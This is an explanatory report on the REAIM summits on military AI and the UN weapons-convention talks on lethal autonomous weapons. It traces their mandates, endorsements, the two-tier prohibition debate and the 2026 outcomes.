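# The REAIM Summits on Military AI and the UN Talks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons

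## Two forums: the weapons convention in Geneva and the REAIM summits

Governments discuss the military uses of artificial intelligence in two main international forums. The older one is a group of government experts that has met at the United Nations in Geneva since 2017 under a UN weapons treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group works on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The newer forum is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. Two more followed, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. REAIM is outside the UN, covers all kinds of military AI and produces non-binding texts.

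The Netherlands already supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons when it started REAIM. In June 2022 its cabinet accepted in full a recommendation from two advisory councils to work for such a ban, and suggested a new CCW agreement as one way to get it (Dutch government, *Kabinetsreactie op het AIV/CAVV advies ‘Autonome wapensystemen’*, 2022). By 2025 a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, was chairing the Geneva group. Why did a country that supported a treaty in Geneva open a second forum elsewhere, and how did that affect the first? There has been more reason to ask since November 2026, when the CCW's parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

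### The CCW and its expert group

States expand the CCW over time by adding protocols. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the convention itself contains only general provisions, such as the rules for joining and for adopting new protocols. The bans and restrictions are in the five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and munitions left over after fighting ends. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*.

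States join the CCW and each of its protocols separately. In March 2025 the convention had 128 parties, while the protocols had between 96 and 121 each, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that joined it. It would still be a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that obliges its members), whereas a political declaration only records what governments intend.

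Only parties to the CCW can make decisions in its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, but states outside the convention, international organisations such as the Red Cross, and campaign groups can attend as observers. Their access depends on the parties' goodwill. The parties negotiated the group's current mandate in November 2023 in closed meetings that excluded observers, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks. A year later, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the whole annual meeting had to proceed informally, as Varella (2024) reported for the same organisation in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

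Russia could do this because the CCW works by consensus, which in practice means that no party objects. The GGE's terms of reference, reprinted in its report for that year by the United Nations (2022), require it to work and adopt its reports by consensus. The chair circulates a draft, and delegations ask for deletions or softer words. If one of them holds out, the rest can accept its wording or end the session without an agreed report.

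The attempt to define the weapons shows how the rule works in practice. States have no agreed definition of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the CCW's term, according to UNODA's *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023). In May 2023 the chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, put one into his draft report, describing systems that can "identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further intervention". This was close to the working definition most people already used. China found the language unclear and Russia thought the group had not discussed the matter enough, according to Boulanin in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, and the definition failed. In November 2026 Russia's refusal also kept the word "negotiate" out of the Review Conference's final report, according to *Russia and the United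 States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Løvold, who works for an advocacy group.

The UN General Assembly can vote instead. On 1 November 2023 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. In Geneva, Russia's objection alone would have blocked it. This comparison slightly overstates the Assembly's advantage, because states find it easier to vote for a report than for a prohibition, and the resolution asked for little more than a report from the secretary-general.

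The case for staying with consensus is also serious. In its June 2022 reply to the advisory councils, the Dutch government noted that some states and campaigners wanted to move the talks to another forum, as had happened with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. It preferred the CCW because all the relevant players, including the military powers, take part in it, and it doubted that a treaty without them would be effective. On this view, the veto is worth accepting because it keeps the countries that build the weapons in the talks.

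### From discussion to "elements of an instrument"

The group's mandates have grown slowly. On 15 November 2013 the parties agreed, on a French proposal, to hold a meeting of experts the following May. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2013), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, called agreement by consensus "a rare feat" in disarmament diplomacy. The mandate was modest. The experts were "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They met informally for a few days each year from 2014 to 2016. In 2015 the chair reported under his own responsibility, so the report committed no government. For 2016 the parties also allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus, according to UNODA.

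That December, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference replaced the informal meetings with a formal body, the GGE, which began work in 2017. In 2019 the GGE produced eleven nonbinding guiding principles, which the Dutch cabinet judged to be the most tangible result of the process up to 2022. The Sixth Review Conference extended the group's work in December 2021.

By 2023 the parties were arguing over whether the group should start negotiating. Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The United States held that the existing mandate still had room for different views of the outcome. Damico suggested as a compromise that the group "develop a single set of measures", but the United States and a few others questioned that too. The May session ended without agreement, so the question went to the annual meeting of the parties in November.

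The wording they agreed on has governed the talks since. Under the decision, which UNODA publishes in full, the group still works by consensus and is to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", together with other possible measures. "Elements" are components that could later be used to draft an agreement, so formulating them stops short of negotiating one. The "instrument" could be a protocol, a political declaration or something in between, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted none could both accept the phrase. The parties did, however, ask for text, whereas the 2013 mandate had called only for discussion. They gave the group 20 days of meetings over two years and told it to report to the Seventh Review Conference.

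As chair, In den Bosch kept an evolving draft of those elements, called the "rolling text". UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) lists its contents: a working description of the weapons, prohibitions and restrictions, accountability, measures to reduce risk, and the application of international humanitarian law. This law governs conduct in armed conflict and includes the rules of distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (not causing civilian harm excessive to the military gain) and precaution. The draft also included the two-tier approach, a proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

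### Where REAIM came from

The Dutch government's letters to parliament trace REAIM to a parliamentary motion of 24 April 2019. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) asked the government to push, with like-minded countries, for a treaty or other binding rules on new potential weapons of mass destruction. The motion mentioned neither AI nor autonomous weapons, but by September 2019 the foreign minister, Blok (2019), was already answering a parliamentary question about how he was following it up in the GGE in Geneva. The question gave "drones and killer robots" as examples of the weapons meant. Accounts of REAIM often begin instead with a 2021 decision of the Dutch parliament. Boulanin's does, and DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the summit to a 2021 motion for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

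In 2021 the Dutch cabinet decided to hold an international conference on AI and arms control. The foreign minister told parliament on 11 October, in the *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021), that the conference was planned for late 2022 as a further step in carrying out the 2019 motion. The newspaper's description fits a different motion, Van Ginneken's *Motie van het lid Van Ginneken c.s* (2021), which called on the government to argue for a CCW protocol or a separate treaty. That motion cannot have led to the conference because it dates from December 2021, two months after the announcement, but it may explain the confusion.

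Parliament had asked for binding rules on weapons, but the cabinet proposed a conference on the responsible use of military AI within existing international law, which might lead to agreements later. Ministers then moved the conference to early 2023 to fit around other international meetings, and found South Korea willing to co-host.

They also gave the summit a broader subject than the GGE's. In July 2022, the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022) described this subject as AI in the use of force and in the preparation and decisions that lead up to it. That includes autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, software that advises people on military decisions such as target selection but does not itself apply force. The summit's programme also covered cyber defence and nuclear command. The ministers added that they did not intend to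 take decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

### A summit instead of a negotiation

Around 200 people, mostly from governments, usually attend a GGE session. The REAIM summit in The Hague drew about 2,000 by the Dutch government's count and 2,500 by Boulanin's. Eighty governments sent delegations, some led by ministers. Companies demonstrated products, universities ran an academic forum, students played a war game, and outside organisations ran most of the more than 45 break-out sessions. Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, was listed as a speaker. Because the summit was a public conference and GGE sessions are drafting meetings, the summit's higher attendance shows that it drew more attention but is little evidence of which forum could produce rules.

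The first summit's outcome text, the Dutch government's *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), reflects this mixed audience. Its 25 paragraphs address industry and universities as well as states, and most of the practical ones open with verbs like "invite" and "encourage". The text says that states should develop national strategies on responsible military AI and that companies should share good practice within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. It warns both that adopting AI slowly may bring military disadvantage and that adopting it hastily may cause harm. It mentions neither the CCW nor autonomous weapons. The later texts, the Blueprint for Action from Seoul and the Pathways to Action from A Coruña, are also non-binding.

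At the summit, the Dutch government also announced a Global Commission of experts to advise on rules for military AI. The commission published its final report in September 2025. The United States presented its own text at the summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which is separate from the Call to Action but also non-binding.

No government can veto the final text of a REAIM summit. A government that dislikes the text can withhold its endorsement, and the others go ahead. The organisers can therefore always end with a document, which the GGE cannot guarantee, but the document's weight depends entirely on which governments endorse it.

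### Who endorsed what

| Summit | Text | States attending | Endorsements | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 80 | 57 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Over 90 | 61 | Yes | No | Not confirmed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 at the close, 45 later | No | No | No |

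China was among the endorsers at the 2023 summit in The Hague, though some reporting has this wrong. It is the eighth name on the official list published by the Dutch government (2023), and Dutch ministers named China and the United States as endorsers when they answered questions in parliament that April. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters dispatch from A Coruña (Waldersee, 2026), treats the first two summits as one and says around 60 nations, "excluding China", endorsed a blueprint, which is true only of the 2024 summit in Seoul. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, also reports that both powers endorsed in 2023, only the United States in 2024, and neither in 2026.

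Russia is not on the 2023 or 2026 list. For Seoul, the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives a total of 61 states but does not name them.

The 2023 figure may also overstate support. According to Boulanin, the organisers listed states as endorsers unless they opted out, as India, Brazil and South Africa did, so some of the 57 may simply not have objected.

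The fall in 2026 is harder to explain away. Only 35 states had signed when the summit closed on 5 February, and RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. The undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* has 45 states. Even if all 45 attended, they made up 53 per cent of the states present, compared with 71 per cent in The Hague. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of joint statements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

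The membership changed as well as shrank. The Dutch and Spanish lists share 33 names. Twenty-four of the 2023 endorsers are missing from the later list, including Poland, the three Baltic states, Qatar, Kuwait and the two great powers. Twelve states are new, including Austria, Panama and the Philippines, three of the four governments that Boulanin names as pushing in Geneva in 2023 for negotiations on a binding instrument.

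## What REAIM's organisers meant by complementing the Geneva talks

REAIM's texts describe the summits as complementary to other talks on military AI, including those in Geneva. "Complementary" can mean at least three things: that one forum covers subjects the other leaves out, that one prepares ideas the other later turns into rules, or that both work on the same subject on the understanding that neither prejudges the other's results. A forum can be complementary in one sense but not another. A summit that avoided autonomous weapons would cover other subjects and prejudge nothing, but it might never produce ideas that negotiators in Geneva could use.

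### The wording of the three summit texts

The 2023 Call to Action, which the Dutch government published, does not describe how REAIM relates to the Geneva talks, since it mentions neither the CCW nor autonomous weapons. The closest passage is paragraph 5, where the endorsers recognise "the work done by many actors" on military AI, including "international initiatives". That phrase could equally refer to the GGE or to NATO's work on responsible AI. The omission fits the Dutch ministers' 2022 assurance that decisions on autonomous weapons would stay in the CCW.

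Outsiders were also left to describe how the summit related to the Geneva talks. A month after the summit, Vestner and François-Blouin wrote in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* that it had broadened a discussion focused on autonomous weapons to military uses of AI in general. They were less sure that China, or states that want a complete ban, such as Austria and South Africa, would take much part.

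The Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) issued in Seoul, names the GGE in paragraph 19, along with the REAIM summits, the US-led Political Declaration and the discussions in two other disarmament bodies. According to the paragraph, these initiatives should be "synergistic and complementary" and "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora". "Without prejudice" is a standard reservation in diplomatic texts. A government that endorsed the Blueprint's call for "appropriate human involvement" could still argue in Geneva for a stricter rule, or for no rule, and nobody could fairly say it had already conceded the point.

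The Blueprint promises not to prejudge the GGE's results, but the paragraph does not rank the forums, give any of them a particular role, or explain "complementary" further. Read literally, "other fora" might mean forums that are not on the list, though it more likely means that each initiative leaves the others free to reach their own results.

The wording changed again in A Coruña. The Pathways to Action describes REAIM in paragraph 2 as a platform to "incubate and nurture ideas to complement and reinforce parallel initiatives". Here complementing means preparing ideas for other initiatives. REAIM might be good at this because, according to paragraph 5, it brings in technical, industrial, operational and legal experts who can "generate, test, and refine practical ideas". HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, similarly argues for dividing the work, with some forums setting technical standards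 and others negotiating. It argues that coordinated forums can "reinforce rather than duplicate each other".

Paragraph 3 of the Pathways notes the GGE's "ongoing work", but only in a list of developments since the Seoul summit. The text has no procedure for sending ideas to Geneva, so an idea from A Coruña would reach the GGE only if a CCW party or an observer raised it there. It is unclear whether the GGE is one of the "parallel initiatives", because the full phrase refers to initiatives "for the promotion of responsible AI in the military domain", and the GGE's mandate covers a class of weapons. The Pathways also drops the Blueprint's "without prejudice" reservation. The drafters may have seen little need for it, since the only recommendation that mentions weapons is to conduct legal reviews of them.

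### A system that proposes human targets

A decision-support system shows how far the two forums cover different subjects. Suppose an army uses software to find enemy fighters. The software combines phone records, drone video and older intelligence, gives each person a score, and shows an operator the names and locations of those who score highest. The operator approves or rejects each strike, and an aircrew carries out the approved ones. The software may largely determine who dies, but it does not itself apply force.

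On most readings, decision-support software is outside the GGE's subject when a person decides on each strike and other people carry it out. It is well within REAIM's subject. Paragraph 4 of the Blueprint lists "AI-enabled decision-support systems for combat operations" among the uses that deserve particular attention. According to paragraph 12 of the Pathways, such systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the degree of human involvement should take account of factors such as the operator's training and fatigue. Even the Call to Action, which is much more general, asks for human oversight that allows for people's limited time and capacity.

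An army that followed the Pathways would train its operators before they used the software, test it for this use and keep an audit trail. It would also have a clear process for investigating a strike that went wrong. These are useful precautions, and the GGE is not working on them for this kind of software. But they are voluntary, and none of the three texts specifies how long an operator must spend on each name or what evidence the operator should check independently.

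The two subjects become harder to separate as the operator does less. If the operator has a few seconds to review each name and approves nearly all of them, and the software then sends the coordinates straight to an armed drone, a person still formally intervenes. Whether this counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how much intervention is enough, which the GGE has not settled.

As the GGE's chair, In den Bosch gave a briefing in New York in May 2025, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, in which he asked whether an operator who merely takes a device out of its box has intervened. "Probably not," he answered, "but where exactly do we draw the line". He had proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for the rolling text. In February 2026, the Pathways recommended much the same for decision-support systems, namely human involvement appropriate to the operational context.

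REAIM's texts also overlap with the GGE's subject. The Blueprint lists "AI-enabled weapons" first among the uses that deserve attention. The term covers autonomous weapons, such as a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself, as well as weapons that are not autonomous, such as a missile that uses image recognition to stay on a target a soldier has chosen. Paragraph 9 also calls for measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", the subject of much of the GGE's debate.

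REAIM overlapped with the Geneva talks from the start, because the Dutch ministers' 2022 description of its subject was broad enough to include autonomous weapons. Covering other subjects can therefore be only part of what the organisers meant by complementing the talks. On autonomous weapons, they relied on a promise not to prejudge the GGE's discussions.

### What the two hosts wanted in Geneva

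The Netherlands wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons from the GGE and a wider discussion from REAIM. Three months after the summit in The Hague, it told the GGE that it supported "a legally binding document" on autonomous weapons and favoured the two-tier approach (In den Bosch, 2023, *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva*). In the same speech, it said that REAIM had laid the foundations for discussing future norms on "the broader topic of AI in the military domain". It did not suggest that the summits would prepare material for the GGE.

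He was speaking for the Dutch government then. From 2024 he chaired the GGE, and a chair needs a text that opponents of a treaty can also accept. In his 2025 briefing he mentioned that the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had called for a legally binding instrument, and described this as "beyond our present mandate". This does not necessarily mean that the Dutch government had changed its mind.

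He also defended the slow pace of the talks, much as his government had defended the CCW in 2022. He said a slower consensus was better than a quick result with little support among the main military powers. By that standard, REAIM would have been a poor place to make rules on autonomous weapons, since none of the United States, China and Russia endorsed its 2026 text.

In the same briefing, In den Bosch gave a practical reason for having other forums. They take up topics that the GGE does not discuss, or does not discuss in detail, because it has a narrow mandate, an urgent task and few meeting days. He meant initiatives on autonomous weapons, including the consultations he was addressing, and he did not name REAIM. But the division of subjects is less clear if, on his account, another forum can complement the GGE by discussing aspects of autonomous weapons that the GGE neglects, as well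 as other kinds of military AI.

The Dutch government continued to identify itself with the GGE's work. When the group reached consensus in September 2026, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced it as a step that the Netherlands "in its capacity as Chair, helped shape", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Having chaired the GGE for three years, the Netherlands is unlikely to have wanted to replace it, but it could have wanted an alternative in case the GGE failed.

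South Korea put the GGE first more explicitly. In a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, it called the GGE "the most appropriate forum" for developing rules on autonomous weapons and wanted the parties to remain "fully focused" on the group's mandate (Republic of Korea, 2024). The General Assembly was about to add informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, and South Korea looked forward to them as a way to help fulfil that mandate.

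In the paper, other meetings on autonomous weapons were to serve the GGE, which is a clearer ranking than anything in the Blueprint from the summit South Korea had just hosted. The paper does not mention REAIM, so it does not explain how the summits would serve the GGE. It praises the rolling text and the chair's efforts to build consensus but does not call for a treaty. The two hosts agreed that rules on autonomous weapons belonged in Geneva, but only the Dutch statement asks for binding rules.

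### Military AI in the General Assembly

In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea also took the broader subject to the UN General Assembly. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved their resolution by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it. The full Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/239.

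*UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The General Assembly also asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, focusing specifically on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The sponsors divided the two subjects much more plainly than in any REAIM text, and left autonomous weapons to the existing talks. The resulting report, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), summarises the opportunities and challenges that governments saw.

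The General Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. According to UNODA, the resolution set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva to discuss the secretary-general's report, proposals for norms and "next steps". Because the exchanges started from the report, they kept its focus on uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

Introducing the draft in November, the Dutch delegate proposed going step by step and said, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). This again was a promise not to prejudge results, now applied to the UN's own discussion of military AI. Belarus did not accept that a new discussion was needed and wanted states to deal with military AI in existing bodies, namely the GGE and the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all UN members. However,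 the GGE could not take up software that only proposes targets unless every CCW party agreed to widen its mandate, and it would then have to fit the extra work into its few meeting days.

The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026 and were, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the first such gathering under UN auspices. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) says that multilateral talks on military AI had until recently been largely confined to autonomous weapons. Discussion of autonomous weapons had meanwhile spread from Geneva to New York, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's review of 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

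According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), delegates in June discussed many issues familiar from REAIM and the GGE, but focused mainly on which forum should come next. Most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and many saw an open-ended working group, which any member state can join, as the obvious choice. China supported a new process. The United States, which had endorsed the first two REAIM texts, had voted against resolution 80/58 and did not attend. Russia, a critic of REAIM, attended and insisted that any such dialogue work by consensus.

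A permanent UN process of this kind would cover the subject that had set REAIM apart from the GGE. The summits would then have to offer something else, most plausibly the place the Pathways describes, where companies and researchers work out ideas with governments. The Pathways was written after both resolutions and cites them, which may be why it emphasises incubating ideas so heavily.

Some people had expected the REAIM summit in A Coruña to be the last, but Kenya used the June meeting to announce a fourth, to be held in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security suggests that it could usefully give countries of the global south better access to the companies that develop the technology.

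The First Committee would vote in the autumn of 2026, before the CCW's Review Conference decided the GGE's future in November. The sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, could therefore either propose a new process without knowing whether it would run alongside an active GGE, or wait and lose momentum.

On 30 October the committee approved the third Seoul-led resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, which sounds more regular than the June exchanges but less formal than a working group. Autonomous weapons remained the subject of a separate resolution, supported by 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

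Three weeks later, the CCW's parties agreed to start drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they left open whether it would be binding. A government worried about software that proposes human targets can raise the issue in Nairobi and in the new UN dialogue, but on most readings such software still falls outside the instrument the GGE will draft.

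## The two-tier approach and how much of it appears in REAIM's texts

Most states in the GGE want two tiers of rules on autonomous weapons. The first would prohibit certain weapons, and the second would limit how states develop and use the rest. Most of the written proposals for the group's 2023 session already had this structure, according to Boulanin. But their sponsors disagreed about which weapons to prohibit, and a government can support "two tiers" while proposing to prohibit almost no weapons.

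### Which weapons to prohibit

The choice matters for a weapon such as a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and dives into it. Suppose an army launches one over a valley where it expects enemy infantry. The commander limits it to four square kilometres and 40 minutes. Onboard software compares images from a camera and a heat sensor with a stored profile of an armed fighter, then steers the munition into the first person who matches, without anyone approving the strike.

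The narrowest proposal is to prohibit only weapons that no army could use lawfully, such as inherently indiscriminate ones. The draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists draft articles on prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law", submitted that year by Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Such a ban would probably not cover the munition, because an army could use it lawfully in some places, such as a stretch of front line that all civilians have left. Using it over a village might well be unlawful, but that would not make the weapon itself unlawful.

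The *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots delivered to the GGE in March, argued that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow such control, as well as unpredictable ones. In the case of the munition, the commander chose the area and the time, and the army chose the profile, but nobody knew whom it would kill. Whether it would fail this test depends on what counts as meaningful control.

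The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, meaning those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ban would cover the munition wherever the army uses it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because a person who matches the profile may be a civilian or a wounded or surrendering fighter. It also warns that police forces might use such weapons and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them.

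This test is the easiest to apply, since a lawyer needs to know only what the profile represents. It also goes furthest beyond existing law, which allows armies to attack enemy fighters. Russia opposes going beyond existing law. In September 2026 its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Read literally, the ICRC's ban would also not cover a munition that recognises tanks, although destroying the tank would kill its crew.

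### The 2019 principles and the 2023 report

In its eleven guiding principles of 2019, the GGE affirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to machines. It also affirmed that interaction between people and machines should ensure lawful use (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The principles did not prohibit any weapon, and the group left open whether a treaty, a political declaration or something else should follow.

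Damico's draft report of May 2023 was the first serious attempt to get the GGE to adopt both tiers. The table compares the draft with what the group adopted, using Boulanin's account of the objections.

| Subject | Damico's draft | Main objections | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No use of weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and controlled" as the law requires | Russia wanted to delete the sentence | No use of weapons "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" |
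| Human control | Users can interrupt or disable the weapon where feasible | United States and United Kingdom: existing law does not require this | "Control" is needed to uphold compliance with the law |
| Predictability | Systems are sufficiently predictable and reliable | United States, United Kingdom, Russia and Israel: not a requirement of existing law | Omitted |
| Accountability | Chain of command, design that makes responsibility traceable, training, investigation of incidents | Russia: matters for each state; India: opposed the wording on responsibility and investigations | Training only |

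Boulanin calls the surviving prohibition, in paragraph 21(b), "rather tautological" because it tells states not to use weapons that they cannot use lawfully. Austria, Cuba and Ecuador had instead wanted a ban on weapons that are not predictable, explainable and traceable. The American and British governments had already adopted principles of this sort for their own armed forces, but they objected to the GGE presenting them as requirements of humanitarian law.

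Austria and Mexico answered that existing law should not limit new requirements, because the CCW exists to develop the law further. Most later disputes over the two tiers return to this question. If the first tier only restates existing law, an agreement would not change whether the munition is legal, though it might make it harder for governments to dispute what the law means.

Paragraph 21(c), on control, also dropped the word "human" before "control". Austria regretted the change, but without that concession the report would not have mentioned control at all. The draft would have required the army to have a way to call off the munition after launch where feasible, but the adopted sentence does not rule out a munition that nobody can recall.

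### The rolling text of 2024 to 2026

As chair from 2024, In den Bosch restored much of what Damico had lost. According to Digital Watch, a version dated 8 November 2024 prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". "Context-appropriate" means that the control required varies with the place and the mission. An army might need to watch a weapon constantly in a city but could leave it unsupervised for longer at sea.

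The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, no longer has that prohibition. It describes context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed" for lawful use, and lists measures by which states "should" ensure it. This moved human control from the first tier to the second. The 2024 version would have prohibited a munition without enough human control. Under the 2025 version, an army that used one in a strike would have neglected measures it should take, but the strike would be unlawful only if it broke another rule.

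The first tier still went beyond the 2023 report. It would have prohibited using autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. States were also to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully, apart from the minimum needed for training and countermeasures.

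The second tier was more detailed. Those responsible should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system should not be able to significantly change its mission on its own, for example by learning in flight. Operators should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or disable itself. States should review the weapon's legality, test it in realistic simulations and train its operators. States "must" also have internal procedures for investigating possible violations.

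The commander's four square kilometres and 40 minutes are limits of this kind. But under the same text, states were also to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Since people are not objects, a munition that seeks out people seems to conflict with that restriction, even though the text does not explicitly ban targeting them.

That restriction had been dropped by July 2026, when In den Bosch circulated a draft report based on the rolling text. The ICRC wanted it restored in a stricter form that would limit targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has returned to civilian use. The ICRC nevertheless called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty.

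Many governments also reasoned that they could try to strengthen the first tier once negotiations began, whereas holding out for a stronger text could leave them with none. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text ready for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported using the elements for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

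### The GGE's 2026 report

On 3 September 2026, in the GGE's final week, In den Bosch also removed the text's paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland thought the revised draft still had the logic of two tiers but warned against diluting it further. The main changes that In den Bosch listed that morning included neither of the ICRC's additions.

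The group adopted its report the next day, and UNODA lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. It contains a description of autonomous weapons, something the GGE had failed to agree on in 2023. Before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood this description, according to the United Nations transcript. He said it applies according to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a system that itself chooses targets within a class, but he distinguished this from a "specific group of targets" that military personnel have determined, such as a particular formation.

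The loitering munition therefore counts as an autonomous weapon if the army gives it only the profile "armed fighter". If officers have identified one platoon and send the munition after it, a government might argue that it is not an autonomous weapon. The munition could use the same sensors and software in both cases.

Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations that show how little some governments thought they had conceded. It read every "must" in the text as reflecting a state's existing obligations, and said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. It also understood the report to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, choosing the munition's profile, area and flight time could be enough control. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on the international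 law blog EJIL: Talk!, is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

The phrase on human control may also have changed. Türkiye spoke of "control and human judgment", as did In den Bosch when he presented the report the following week. In that order, "human" no longer clearly describes "control", much as in 2023. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted the agreed elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol.

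### What the Seventh Review Conference decided

The GGE had recommended that the CCW's parties endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide how the work should continue, so even an endorsement would not have settled what belongs in each tier. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding instrument, but In den Bosch thought in March that states would miss it (Al-Monitor, 2026).

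The Review Conference ended early on Saturday 21 November after negotiations that lasted through the night. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the United States was among those that opposed a mandate to do so, according to Ziegler. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes Russia as reluctant too. The parties gave the GGE two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide its legal form.

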